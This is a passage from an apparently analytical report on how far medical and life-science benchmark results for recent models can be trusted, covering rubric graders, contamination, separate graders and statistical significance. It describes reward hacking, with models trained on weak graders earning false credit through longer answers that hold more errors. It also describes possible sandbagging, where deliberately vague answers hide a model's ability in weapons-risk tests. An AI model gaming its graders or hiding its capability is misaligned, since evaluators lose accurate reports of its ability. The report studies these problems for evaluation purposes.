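Retrieval can also help earlier, when someone writes the criteria. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (2026) generates criteria grounded in medical knowledge and tests them on near-miss errors (answers that are almost right). It reports that using the criteria as feedback improved answers by 9.2%. According to Farrow and colleagues, however, the near-miss errors were written to contradict the criteria. Such a test shows whether a grader notices errors the rubric covers, but not how many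 errors the rubric leaves out.

Language models aren't yet reliable at finding weak criteria either. When Dixit and Hosseini had a model look for flaws in HealthBench Professional, it flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or too rigid. The rate varied severalfold across five models. A laboratory could use such a model to choose criteria for physicians to review, but letting it rewrite criteria unsupervised would be risky.

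### How often real answers contain such errors

The planted errors are artificial and could be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Each edit changed as little as possible and had to read naturally, which makes it harder to notice. A model that has misunderstood a case may repeat the mistake throughout its answer and fail several criteria. But its wrong advice may also fit its wrong diagnosis so well that nothing looks out of place. The HealthBench results also come from 500 conversations, one tenth of the full set.

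The study measures how often a benchmark misses a known error, not how often models make such errors. Missing dosage errors would hardly affect the accuracy of the benchmark's score if Astra gave a hundredfold overdose in one answer out of 100,000. But if one answer out of 50 had a wrong dose or threshold, users would face a serious risk that wasn't reflected in the score. On *WHBench*, more than a quarter of the answers from each of two leading models had safety problems, which suggests serious errors are not always rare. However, that test covers only women's health and uses a broader definition of harm.

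The Astra card doesn't report how often Astra's health answers contain clinical errors. OpenAI could estimate this by asking physicians to read a random sample of answers from Astra and Sol and mark every mistake that could harm a patient, without a rubric limiting what they look for.

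## Ruling out gains from training on the benchmark or its grader

Even if a grader caught every dangerous mistake, a measured improvement could disappear on new questions. A model's score can rise because its training data included the test, because its developer trained it on criteria similar to the test's, or because it learned habits that one particular grader rewards. Recalling test questions does not help patients, but training on physicians' criteria may improve the model's advice.

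In the Astra card, OpenAI gives readers little help in telling these causes apart.

| Cause of a higher score | Evidence that would reveal it | What OpenAI discloses for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | A lower score on similar questions written after training | Diverse, filtered data; no check for HealthBench |
| Training on similar criteria | A smaller gain on rubrics written by unconnected physicians | No mention of health criteria in training |
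| Learning what one grader rewards | A smaller gain when physicians or an unfamiliar grader mark the same answers | Neither the training grader nor the test grader |

OpenAI took more care to separate tests from training elsewhere in the card. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had produced no training data. The health section describes no such separation.

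### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes benchmark material. OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and rubrics in May 2025, so copies and discussions of them could have entered the training data of any later model. HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026.

*Excess Separability* (2026) lists routes to contamination other than an exact copy of a test question, including a paraphrase, the document the question came from, and an online discussion of the test. It cites experiments in which training on paraphrased questions raised scores even though a search for matching text missed them. It also cites Magar and Schwartz, who showed that a model can memorise a test question without using it to answer.

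On HealthBench, a model would gain most from memorising the rubric. An experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, suggests how much. They put the criteria for each of 300 medical questions from another collection into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and its score rose from 25 to 75 out of 100. The model could already satisfy most of the criteria, but without seeing them it left out many of the points they required.

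Astra's 64.7 on HealthBench Professional therefore looks too low for a model that had memorised all the rubrics, but recalling some of them would be enough to produce its gain. If recalling a rubric added 30 points to a conversation's score, Astra would need to recall only about 74 more of the 525 rubrics than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

OpenAI could search its training data for the test. Outsiders can't, because developers of closed models don't disclose that data, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes. They can instead show a model the first part of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest. However, *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence that a brief round of reinforcement learning can hide contamination from such tests. Leading models undergo a great deal of reinforcement learning, so a clean result is only weak reassurance. *Benchmark Contamination*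 (2026) makes the general point that these checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

### Cases dated after training

Newer questions remove the need to inspect the training data, since a model can't have trained on a conversation that didn't exist yet. Yan and colleagues designed LiveMedBench around this idea. Every week, their software collects cases from four English and Chinese online communities where verified physicians give advice. It keeps only posts from January 2023 onwards.

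Language models extract the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice from each discussion. The models discard a case if medical literature contradicts the advice, or if the extracted version adds anything that was not in the original. Yan and colleagues report on a version with 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria drawn from the physicians' advice. GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

The team compared 38 models' scores on the full set with their scores on cases dated after each model's training data ended. Where a developer hadn't disclosed that date, the team used the model's release date. Of the 38 models, 32 (84%) scored lower on the later cases. Kimi-K2 had the largest drop, about 4 points.

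This comparison understates the difference between old and new cases, because the full set contains both. If a quarter of the cases came after a model's cut-off, scoring 3 points lower on those cases than on the full set would mean a 4-point gap between older and newer cases.

But contamination is only one possible cause. The newer cases may be harder, which would lower most models' scores together, or they may depend on medical knowledge the models lack. To examine whether missing knowledge was the cause, Yan and colleagues gave six models access to medical literature when testing them on cases from January 2026. The table shows four of those models.

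| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

The literature restored all of Qwen's loss and most of Grok's and GLM's, so missing knowledge probably explains part of the fall. But the literature might also have raised scores on the older cases, and the comparison doesn't show whether it did. The January figures are also imprecise. If the cases were distributed evenly over time, one month would contain about 75. With the standard deviation of 24 points borrowed earlier from HealthBench, the standard error would be 2.8 points, more than GPT-5.2's fall of 2.4.

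LiveMedBench therefore gives only a rough idea of the risk to Astra's score. Scores fall on its later cases by up to about as much as Astra gained over Sol, but old forum posts may help a model less than a published rubric would. A direct test would compare Astra and Sol on new clinician conversations and rubrics written after Astra's training ended. *Benchmark Contamination* argues that even this would be evidence rather than proof, because later rounds of training and web search blur the cut-off date.

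### How criteria become a training reward

A developer can also train on criteria like those in HealthBench without using any of its questions. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the usual method. The model writes several answers to the same question, 16 in their experiments, and a grader marks each one against the rubric. Ordinary code then turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (points for good things included + points for mistakes avoided) ÷ (total points, ignoring minus signs)

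The rubric for the man with chest pain has 18 positive points and an 8-point penalty for recommending aspirin, so the total is 26. Suppose the model writes four answers, all in plain language:

| Answer | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance; take aspirin | 13/26 = 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Call an ambulance | 21/26 = 0.81 | +0.13 |
| Call an ambulance; don't drive | 26/26 = 1.00 | +0.32 |
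| Rest until morning | 11/26 = 0.42 | −0.26 |

Training makes the model more likely to give answers that score above average and less likely to give the others. After many rounds on thousands of questions, the model tends to include what the rubrics reward, even without seeing a rubric.

A grading mistake does more harm in training than in a test. If the grader overlooked the aspirin advice, that answer's reward would rise from 0.50 to 0.81, above the new average of 0.76, and training would then make the dangerous advice more likely.

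### Training on similar criteria

Some researchers openly train on benchmark data. *RubricsTree*, for example, both trains and evaluates a model on conversations from HealthBench Consensus, chosen because the criteria that physicians agree on give a consistent reward.

For *Health-SCORE*, Yang and colleagues at Optum AI condensed thousands of HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones by grouping those with similar meanings. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments. A language model then selects the relevant criteria for each conversation, about 11 or 12 on average. This selection is essential because one of the 29 is that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which would be bad advice for many patients. Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 on HealthBench's health-data tasks with selection, but only 5.1 when all 29 criteria were applied to every conversation.

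The published gains by category come from the GPT-5 test described earlier, in which the model received no extra training. The scores below are GPT-4.1's.

| Category | GPT-5 alone | With criteria in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 22.5 | 49.7 | +27.2 |
| Communication | 54.2 | 65.2 | +11.0 |
| Accuracy | 64.4 | 68.6 | +4.2 |
| Instruction following | 73.7 | 77.6 | +3.9 |
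| Completeness | 57.3 | 59.3 | +2.0 |

GPT-5 had the same medical training in both columns. Telling it what earned marks more than doubled its score for context awareness, so a large gain in that category doesn't require new medical knowledge. Telling it may still improve the answers, because one criterion is to ask for missing information, which most physicians would want the model to do.

Qwen3-8B also did better when trained on the criteria, scoring 34.5 on health-data conversations kept out of its training, compared with 27.8 when the reward covered only following the user's instructions. Training cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, so longer answers can't explain the improvement.

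The rubrics for those conversations came from the same project as the training criteria, so higher scores could mean the model learned good practice or only HealthBench's version of it. Models trained with *Health-SCORE* also outperformed those trained with the other rewards on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark that is more informative here because it has its own criteria for safety and effectiveness. OpenAI could report the same kind of test for Astra, using rubrics from physicians who had no part in HealthBench.

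### Learning what one grader rewards

If the same model grades both training and testing, any habit it wrongly rewards will look like progress. The regrading experiment in *Judging the Judges* (October 2026) shows how much of a gain can remain when the grader changes. Researchers at Berkeley trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions. The table gives two graders' scores for the same answers to 3,931 English HealthBench conversations. One grader, GLM-5.3-Flash, played no part in the training.

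| Grader used in training | Marked by GPT-4o-mini | Marked by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |

When GLM did the grading, the model trained with GPT-4o lost 5 points, while the one trained with an ensemble of two graders lost about 1. The untrained model had scored 25.7 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. If GLM had given it the same score, the gain from training with GPT-4o would shrink from 7.8 points to 2.8. The researchers don't report GLM's score for the untrained model, so some of the fall could come from GLM grading more strictly overall. Overall strictness wouldn't explain why the two models trained with a single OpenAI grader lost the most.

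The ensemble worked partly because it ignored answers on which its graders strongly disagreed. One training question required an answer to name the hormone motilin and the pattern of gut contractions it drives. An answer that named only the hormone got 4.0 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 2.6 from a DeepSeek model. Averaging two graders' marks worked less well. In a test with DeepSeek and Gemini, it produced a model that scored between the two models trained with each grader alone.

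Higher overall scores also hid a possible decline in emergencies. On 132 conversations about definite emergencies, all seven trained models in the researchers' breakdown scored 1 to 6 points below the untrained one. The set is small, so any single model's drop could be due to chance, but the lack of improvement in emergencies is still worrying.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader, and repeated the training with gpt-oss-120b as a stronger one. At regular intervals during training, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the training grader newly judged an answer to have met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

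Many of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion or only implied the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar problem it calls "vacuous credit", and reports better results on medical tasks after adding explicit checks for the required content.

The weak grader's effects did show up on HealthBench. When GPT-4.1 graded responses to 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 and then fell to 27.7, while the scores from the training grader kept rising. Training with the stronger grader instead produced a final score of 31.6. A separate test grader can therefore reveal some of the damage, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it used different graders to train and test Astra.

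### More complete answers with more errors

A better grader doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three frontier models compare answers from before and after training, without giving the panel a rubric. On HealthBench conversations, the trained model's benchmark score had risen from 21.2 to 30.8, but the panel's ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 were mixed.

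| Quality | Change | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Safety | +0.03 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | −0.24 | 4.64 | 4.41 |
| Relevance | −0.27 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Factual correctness | −0.42 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | −1.38 | 5.42 | 4.04 |

Most of HealthBench's rubric weight rewards including something, so a model can easily raise its score by adding material. The average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's length correction would reduce the trained model's gain from 9.6 points to about 1.4, which is much closer to the panel's view. This is a good argument for the correction, though OpenAI estimated the correction's size from other models.

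The panel's ratings aren't physicians' judgements, and they may have been influenced by the instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. The correctness scale also depended on the number of errors, so a longer answer could score lower than a shorter one with the same proportion of false claims. The trained model improved slightly on HealthBench's own criteria for factual correctness. Physicians would have to check the answers to settle the disagreement.

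Astra's raw score on HealthBench Professional rose even though its answers became slightly shorter, so it doesn't show the most obvious sign of this problem. OpenAI also reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations where users had flagged a mistake. Those conversations aren't limited to health, but the result is evidence that Astra doesn't generally sacrifice accuracy for completeness.

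### Large leads from systems built around a model

Companies can raise a benchmark score without training a model, by building a system that searches medical literature, gives a model detailed instructions and checks its draft. Ravichandran and colleagues at Synduct report that their system, DR. INFO, scored 68 on HealthBench Hard, compared with a published 46 for GPT-5. This 22-point lead is far too large to be sampling error on 1,000 conversations.

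The comparison may not be like for like, though. Synduct took the rival models' scores from published results, and it doesn't name its grader or report answer lengths. It says the evaluation used 34 criteria, which is the number in HealthBench Consensus, whereas Hard normally uses criteria written for each conversation. Synduct's scoring code raises every negative score to zero before averaging. Two answers that score −40 and 60 would average 10 under the usual method but 30 under Synduct's. The code also divides by a larger total, which lowers scores, so the net effect is unclear.

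A smaller comparison is more convincing. Synduct ran DR. INFO and two competing assistants on the same 100 conversations. DR. INFO scored 72, OpenEvidence 49 and Pathway 48. The 95% interval for DR. INFO's lead over OpenEvidence ran from 18 to 28 points.

Even so, the test was public, and Synduct says its results help to guide DR. INFO's development. A company that repeatedly tests its system and fixes the weaknesses will gradually fit the system to the test conversations, even if it never trains on them. A system with web search might also find the benchmark online. Synduct could rule that out by checking which pages DR. INFO retrieved.

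Some of DR. INFO's lead may still reflect abilities that are useful to doctors. A search tool can find a current guideline that a model doesn't remember, and DR. INFO scored well for asking about missing context. But *Health-SCORE* shows that instructions alone can produce large gains in asking about missing context. A lead on a public test shows that a system meets the test's criteria on the test's conversations. An outside tester with unpublished cases would need to check whether it also leads on new ones.

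### OpenAI's unpublished tests

Laboratories can reasonably defend training on physicians' criteria. If physicians want a chatbot to recognise emergencies and ask about missing details, rewarding it for doing so is a direct way to improve it. Avoiding such training to keep a benchmark uncontaminated would give patients a worse product. Results from CSEDB suggest the benefits can carry over to criteria the model hasn't trained on.

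OpenAI also offers some evidence that gains on HealthBench Professional carry over to other tests. It says they have been "much more predictive" of improvements on its other held-out tests (those kept separate from training) than gains on the older versions of HealthBench were. If models had simply memorised the public questions, their scores on unpublished questions would probably not rise too.

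This argument is stronger against contamination than against the other explanations. If the unpublished tests use the same grader, a writing style the grader rewards will raise scores on all of them. If the same physicians wrote the rubrics, the model may have learned their preferences. The claim is also about recent models in general, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it compared, how strong the relationship was, or whether Astra itself improved on the unpublished tests.

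From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the published length-adjusted score rose by 8.7 points on HealthBench Professional but by only 0.5 on the original HealthBench. This difference is consistent with both OpenAI's explanation, that the older test is near its noise ceiling, and training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the newer test.

OpenAI could publish the results of its unpublished tests without revealing the questions. For each test, it could give the scores of Sol and Astra with a paired interval, the number of questions, who wrote them and which model graded the answers. If Astra gained about as much on a test written by different physicians and graded by an unfamiliar model, its 4.2-point lead would be unlikely to come from memorising questions or tailoring answers to the grader. A much smaller gain would suggest that the lead depended on features of HealthBench Professional.

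OpenAI would also need to say how often it used those tests to choose between versions of Astra, because keeping the questions out of the training data isn't enough if developers keep picking the version that scores best on them.

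## Reading the biology and chemistry results

AI laboratories also publish biology and chemistry scores with their new models. Many of these questions have one correct answer that a program can check, which avoids much of the error that model graders can introduce. But the tests are often small, and laboratories keep many of them private.

### How the tests are scored

ProteinGym Hard, in the Claude Opus 5 card, relies on laboratory measurements. The model ranks mutant versions of a protein by how well they should work, and Anthropic compares its ranking with published experiments. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A common version, Spearman's, is:

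correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

If the laboratory ranks four mutants 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, every rank is off by one and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Opus 5's score of 47.7% is presumably a correlation of 0.477, not the percentage of mutants the model got right.

Other tests have a fixed answer. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets raw biological data and must work out, for example, which gene the experimenters switched off or which virus infected a patient. The answer comes from the experiment's setup or a separate laboratory test, so it doesn't depend on one scientist's interpretation of the data.

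SpatialBench Verified covers gene activity mapped across slices of tissue, and SingleCellBench covers gene activity in individual cells. Both come from LatchBio, a company that tests AI on biological data. On SpatialBench, a program checks the model's numbers against reference values and allows a set margin of error.

OpenAI's GeneBench Pro also has fixed answers. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 129 problems built on simulated data to ensure that each has a single defensible answer. In one, the model must calculate the risk that a couple will conceive a child with an inherited disease after one partner has tested negative as a carrier. A script checks every number in the reply, and one wrong number fails the whole problem. Li and Ho estimate that a typical problem would take a human expert 10 to 40 hours.

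*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), also from OpenAI, uses rubrics much as HealthBench does. It has 750 tasks by 173 scientists, with about 25 criteria per task and an automated grader. One task asks for an analysis of a cervical cancer sample and a recommended treatment. Its rubric has 76 points, 25 of them for the treatment recommendation. A reply that got everything right except the treatment recommendation would earn 51 points, or 67%, just short of the 70% needed to pass.

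An average score can be much higher than the pass rate on the same tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-science model, passed 36.1% of the tasks but had an average score of 57.6%. The LifeSciBench figures in the Astra launch post are probably average scores, although OpenAI doesn't label them.

The Protein Design test in the Opus 5 card is a less direct measure than ProteinGym. The model invents protein sequences, and the score depends on whether they meet the design constraints, how confidently software predicts that they will fold, and how new they are. A high score doesn't show that the proteins would work in a laboratory.

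The laboratories don't explain how they score three other tests. Anthropic doesn't say how it marks its organic chemistry questions or its two sets of tasks on laboratory protocols (the written steps of an experiment). One protocol set asks the model to extend an existing protocol in new directions, which would be hard to mark without a rubric or a grader. OpenAI gives only a name and two scores for MedChemBench, its internal test of medicinal chemistry.

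### Gains in the two documents

Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine of Anthropic's measures, but the gains were very uneven.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, solved by a human expert | 88.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| BioMysteryBench, not solved by an expert | 42.4 | 34.1 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
| SpatialBench Verified | 66.6 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
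| SingleCellBench | 58.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| ProteinGym Hard | 40.0 | 36.6 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| Protein Design | 32.0 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Organic chemistry | 50.4 | 40.6 | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| Protocols, understanding | 62.3 | 60.5 | 68.1 | 78.4 |
| Protocols, troubleshooting | 59.6 | 62.3 | 66.7 | 61.1 |

Opus 5 scored 16.1 points higher than Opus 4.8 on understanding protocols but only 1.5 points higher on finding and fixing errors in them. On the error task, it also scored below Sonnet 5, a smaller model. A biologist who wants help with a failed experiment would learn more from the error-task result than from an average of all nine results.

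OpenAI's gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra were also uneven:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| MedChemBench | 47.4 | 49.3 | 1.9 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |

In June, Li and Ho reported 28.7% for Sol on GeneBench Pro. Comparing that figure with Astra's 37.1% gives a gain of 8.4 points instead of 4.8. OpenAI refers to numbered versions of GeneBench Pro and LifeSciBench in a footnote to the launch post, so some questions may have changed since June. Reasoning effort also matters a great deal. In the June tests, Sol's score ranged from 3.7% with no reasoning to 28.7% at maximum effort.

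### A 3.3-point lead on 115 problems

On SpatialBench Verified, Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 3.3 points, which is about four of the 115 problems. When each problem is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score is:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of problems)

For Opus 5, that is √(0.725 × 0.275 ÷ 115) = 0.042, or 4.2 points. This is an upper limit, because averaging several attempts at each problem would reduce it. Anthropic presumably did average, since no whole number of correct answers out of 115 gives 72.5% (83 gives 72.2% and 84 gives 73.0%).

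Mythos 5's standard error is up to 4.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is up to 6.0. Opus 5's 3.3-point lead is about half of that, and its 95% interval runs from −8.4 to +15.0. Even if the comparison were paired and the two models' results had a correlation of 0.8, as two OpenAI models' results did on mental-health questions, the standard error would be 2.7 points, still too large for the lead to be significant. Anthropic could settle this with its results for each problem, but the published scores don't establish that Opus 5 is better.

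Anthropic's other leads on problem sets of known size are smaller still when converted into problems.

| Test | Problems | Lead over Mythos 5, in points | Lead in problems | Standard error of Opus 5's score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, solved by an expert | 73 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| BioMysteryBench, not solved by an expert | 17 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| SpatialBench Verified | 115 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
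| SingleCellBench | 195 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on eight of nine measures, and that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one lead. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, one or the other would lead on at least eight measures only about 4% of the time. The real chance is higher because the tests require overlapping skills. In the card's section on weapons risk, Anthropic also concludes from other evidence that Mythos 5 is still the stronger model for weapons-related chemical and biological work.

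Sonnet 5's 1.2-point lead over Opus 5 on troubleshooting is even weaker evidence. If each task is scored right or wrong, an unpaired comparison would need about 12,600 tasks for a lead that small to be significant. Opus 5's 10.3-point lead over Mythos 5 on understanding protocols would need only about 140. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in either set, so readers can't tell whether Opus 5 is really worse at troubleshooting. Anthropic also tests its models with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise, so blocked questions could account for some of the lost points.

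In OpenAI's tests, Astra gained 4.8 points on GeneBench Pro, or about six of 129 problems. The standard error of that gain is up to 5.9 points without pairing and 2.7 with pairing at a correlation of 0.8, so the gain may be real but isn't established. The 0.4-point gain on LifeSciBench is too small to count as progress. It is less than one standard error, even with pairing, if scores vary as much between tasks as they do on HealthBench.

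### Removed problems and excluded attempts

Anthropic removed three problems from the easier part of BioMysteryBench and six from the harder part after outside feedback, leaving 17 of the original 23 hard problems. Opus 5's score of 49.4% is equivalent to solving about 8.4 of those 17. Its score on the original 23 would have been between 37% (if it failed all six removed problems) and 63% (if it solved them all).

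Removing faulty problems is good practice, and it affects every model in the table, but comparing scores from before and after the removal can be misleading. In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the original 23 problems. If it failed all six problems that Anthropic later removed, the same answers would score 41% on the remaining 17. More than half of the apparent 19-point gain from Mythos Preview to Opus 5 could therefore come from the change in the test.

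SpatialBench has a similar history. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) reported accuracies of 20% to 38% on 146 problems. The test later grew to 159 problems, and LatchBio asked experts to solve each one without seeing the answer. It kept the 115 problems for which at least one expert reached the expected answer, according to its *Human Verification of SpatialBench*. Scores rose by 11.6 points on average, while the order of the models stayed the same. So perhaps a third of the difference between 38% and Opus 5's 72.5% comes from dropping problems.

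One of LatchBio's examples shows why it needed the check. An expert had to calculate how closely the activity of two genes was related in bone tissue. The expert reached the intended biological conclusion but reported a correlation of 0.85, while the answer key had 0.62. The result depended heavily on how the data was prepared. A program marks answers consistently even if its answer key is wrong, and this one's margin was too narrow to accept a reasonable alternative.

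In a second round of the same review, new experts solved 21 of the 65 problems that the first experts had failed, so claims that "humans couldn't solve" a problem should be read with caution. LatchBio partly blamed the first experts' failures on their schedule of five or six problems a day. Up to five experts tried each BioMysteryBench problem, so its hard set is probably harder than those 65 problems, but a different panel might still solve some of it.

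Models' successes on the hard set are also less dependable. Of the problems Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once in five attempts, it solved 9% of the easier ones and 44% of the hard ones only once or twice. If Opus 5 behaves similarly, its 49.4% on the hard set doesn't mean it can reliably solve half of those problems.

Excluding attempts had a much smaller effect. On organic chemistry, Opus 5 ran out of time on 10 of 1,260 attempts, and Anthropic left them out. Counting them as failures would lower Opus 5's score from 61.6 to 61.1 and its lead over Mythos 5 from 2.7 points to 2.2. Anthropic reports the number of timeouts and the largest effect they could have, so readers can judge the exclusion.

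### Refusals counted as successes

AI companies also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests are meant to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and someone might get the answer by evading the safeguards. If refusals counted as failures, a company could make a dangerous model look harmless by training it to refuse.

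*GPT-6 Astra System Card* therefore counts refusals as successes in some biological tests, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI calls the result a "conservative upper bound" on performance:

upper bound = (correct answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
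|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 35 | 25 | 40% | 53% | 65% |
| Newer model | 38 | 27 | 35 | 38% | 58% | 73% |

The newer model gave fewer correct answers, but its upper bound is eight points higher because it refused more often. The LessWrong commentary suggests that this explains the few large increases in Astra's biological results. To check this, readers would need each model's refusal count.

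The upper bound is useful for deciding how strong a model's safeguards should be, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help scientists. A scientist gets nothing from a refusal, so the 38% is a closer measure of the newer model's usefulness in a laboratory. The bound accounts only for ability hidden by refusals. If a model gives deliberately vague answers that OpenAI's detectors don't recognise as refusals, its real ability could be higher than the bound.

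### Independent runs of BioMysteryBench

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) covers 30 models tested in November, including Astra, Sol and Opus 5. Every model used the same harness and had at most 200 turns and four hours per problem. Refusals counted as failures. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers, a narrower task than a HealthBench grader's because each problem has a known answer.

| Model | Score | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
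|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.1 | $2.95 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3 | $1.72 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.3 | $3.29 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1 | $1.93 | 18 minutes |

Anthropic's two scores for Opus 5 average 82.4% across all 90 problems, about 3 points above Vals AI's result. The gap is reassuringly small, given that the harness, reasoning effort and treatment of refusals all differed. Astra matched Opus 5's score at about half the cost and in about an eighth of the time.

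Astra's 8.1-point lead over Sol is larger than any of its gains in OpenAI's own science tests. The lead is only 1.3 standard errors if the two models' scores are treated as independent, but would be about 2.8 if their scores on the same problems had a correlation of 0.8. Vals AI's error bars can't show whether the lead comes from the choice of problems, because they reflect only how much the score varied across three runs.

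Vals AI also found that when models failed, they overwhelmingly gave confident wrong answers instead of expressing uncertainty, although OpenAI's models were more willing to leave a question open. Both kinds of failure score zero, but a confident wrong answer is worse for a researcher because it may lead to months of work on the wrong gene.

Most of these tests also cover only one part of a research project. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, models had to reach a scientific conclusion through a longer analysis of single-cell data. Opus 4.8 did best but passed only 16 of 63 runs (25.4%), compared with 58.2% on the shorter SingleCellBench problems in Anthropic's card. Newer models may do better, but a high score on the short problems doesn't show that a model can complete a whole analysis.

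### What a private benchmark can establish

Anthropic has kept many of its life-science tests private, and OpenAI labels MedChemBench as internal. This is reasonable, because privacy limits contamination and some biology questions could help people with harmful aims. If a laboratory runs an old and a new model on the same private test with the same settings, a large enough gain is evidence that the new model is better at those tasks, provided the laboratory hasn't used the test to guide training.

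Outsiders can't check the answer key, however, and faulty problems are common. LatchBio dropped 44 of 159 SpatialBench problems (28%), and Anthropic dropped 9 of 99 from BioMysteryBench. After outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems for GeneBench Pro, Li and Ho withdrew two and corrected others. One reference answer had come from a faulty version of the intended statistical method. Another 47 problems in the final set had no outside review. Anthropic's chemistry and protocol tests probably have some faults of this kind too.

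A private test also can't show how a model compares with its rivals unless the laboratory tests the rivals too. OpenAI's launch table has no score for any competitor on GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench or MedChemBench. Claude Fable's scores are missing because of refusals, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it left out Opus 5 or Gemini.

OpenAI's arrangement for GeneBench Pro is a sensible compromise. The company published ten problems with full explanations, kept 69 private and gave the other 50 to Artificial Analysis, which can test any company's model without making the questions public. Those 50 were harder for most models in June, so a rival's score on them can't be compared directly with the 37.1% in OpenAI's table.

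## Comparing benchmark scores with clinical and patient use

Even if Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional holds up under every check described so far, it is still a lead in written answers marked against a rubric. Three kinds of evidence come closer to what patients care about: whether clinicians prefer the higher-scoring model's answers when they don't know which model wrote them, whether people who consult that model make better decisions, and whether patients do better when their clinicians use it. Researchers have collected all three, but mostly with models older than Astra.

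### Clinicians judging answers blind

In a June 2026 Nature Medicine paper, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general models with two tools built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, they used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 real questions that physicians had asked language models. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to the physicians' questions blind. Three of the twelve assessed each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

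| Tool | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | Upper tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | Upper tier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | Upper tier |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | Lower tier |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | Lower tier |

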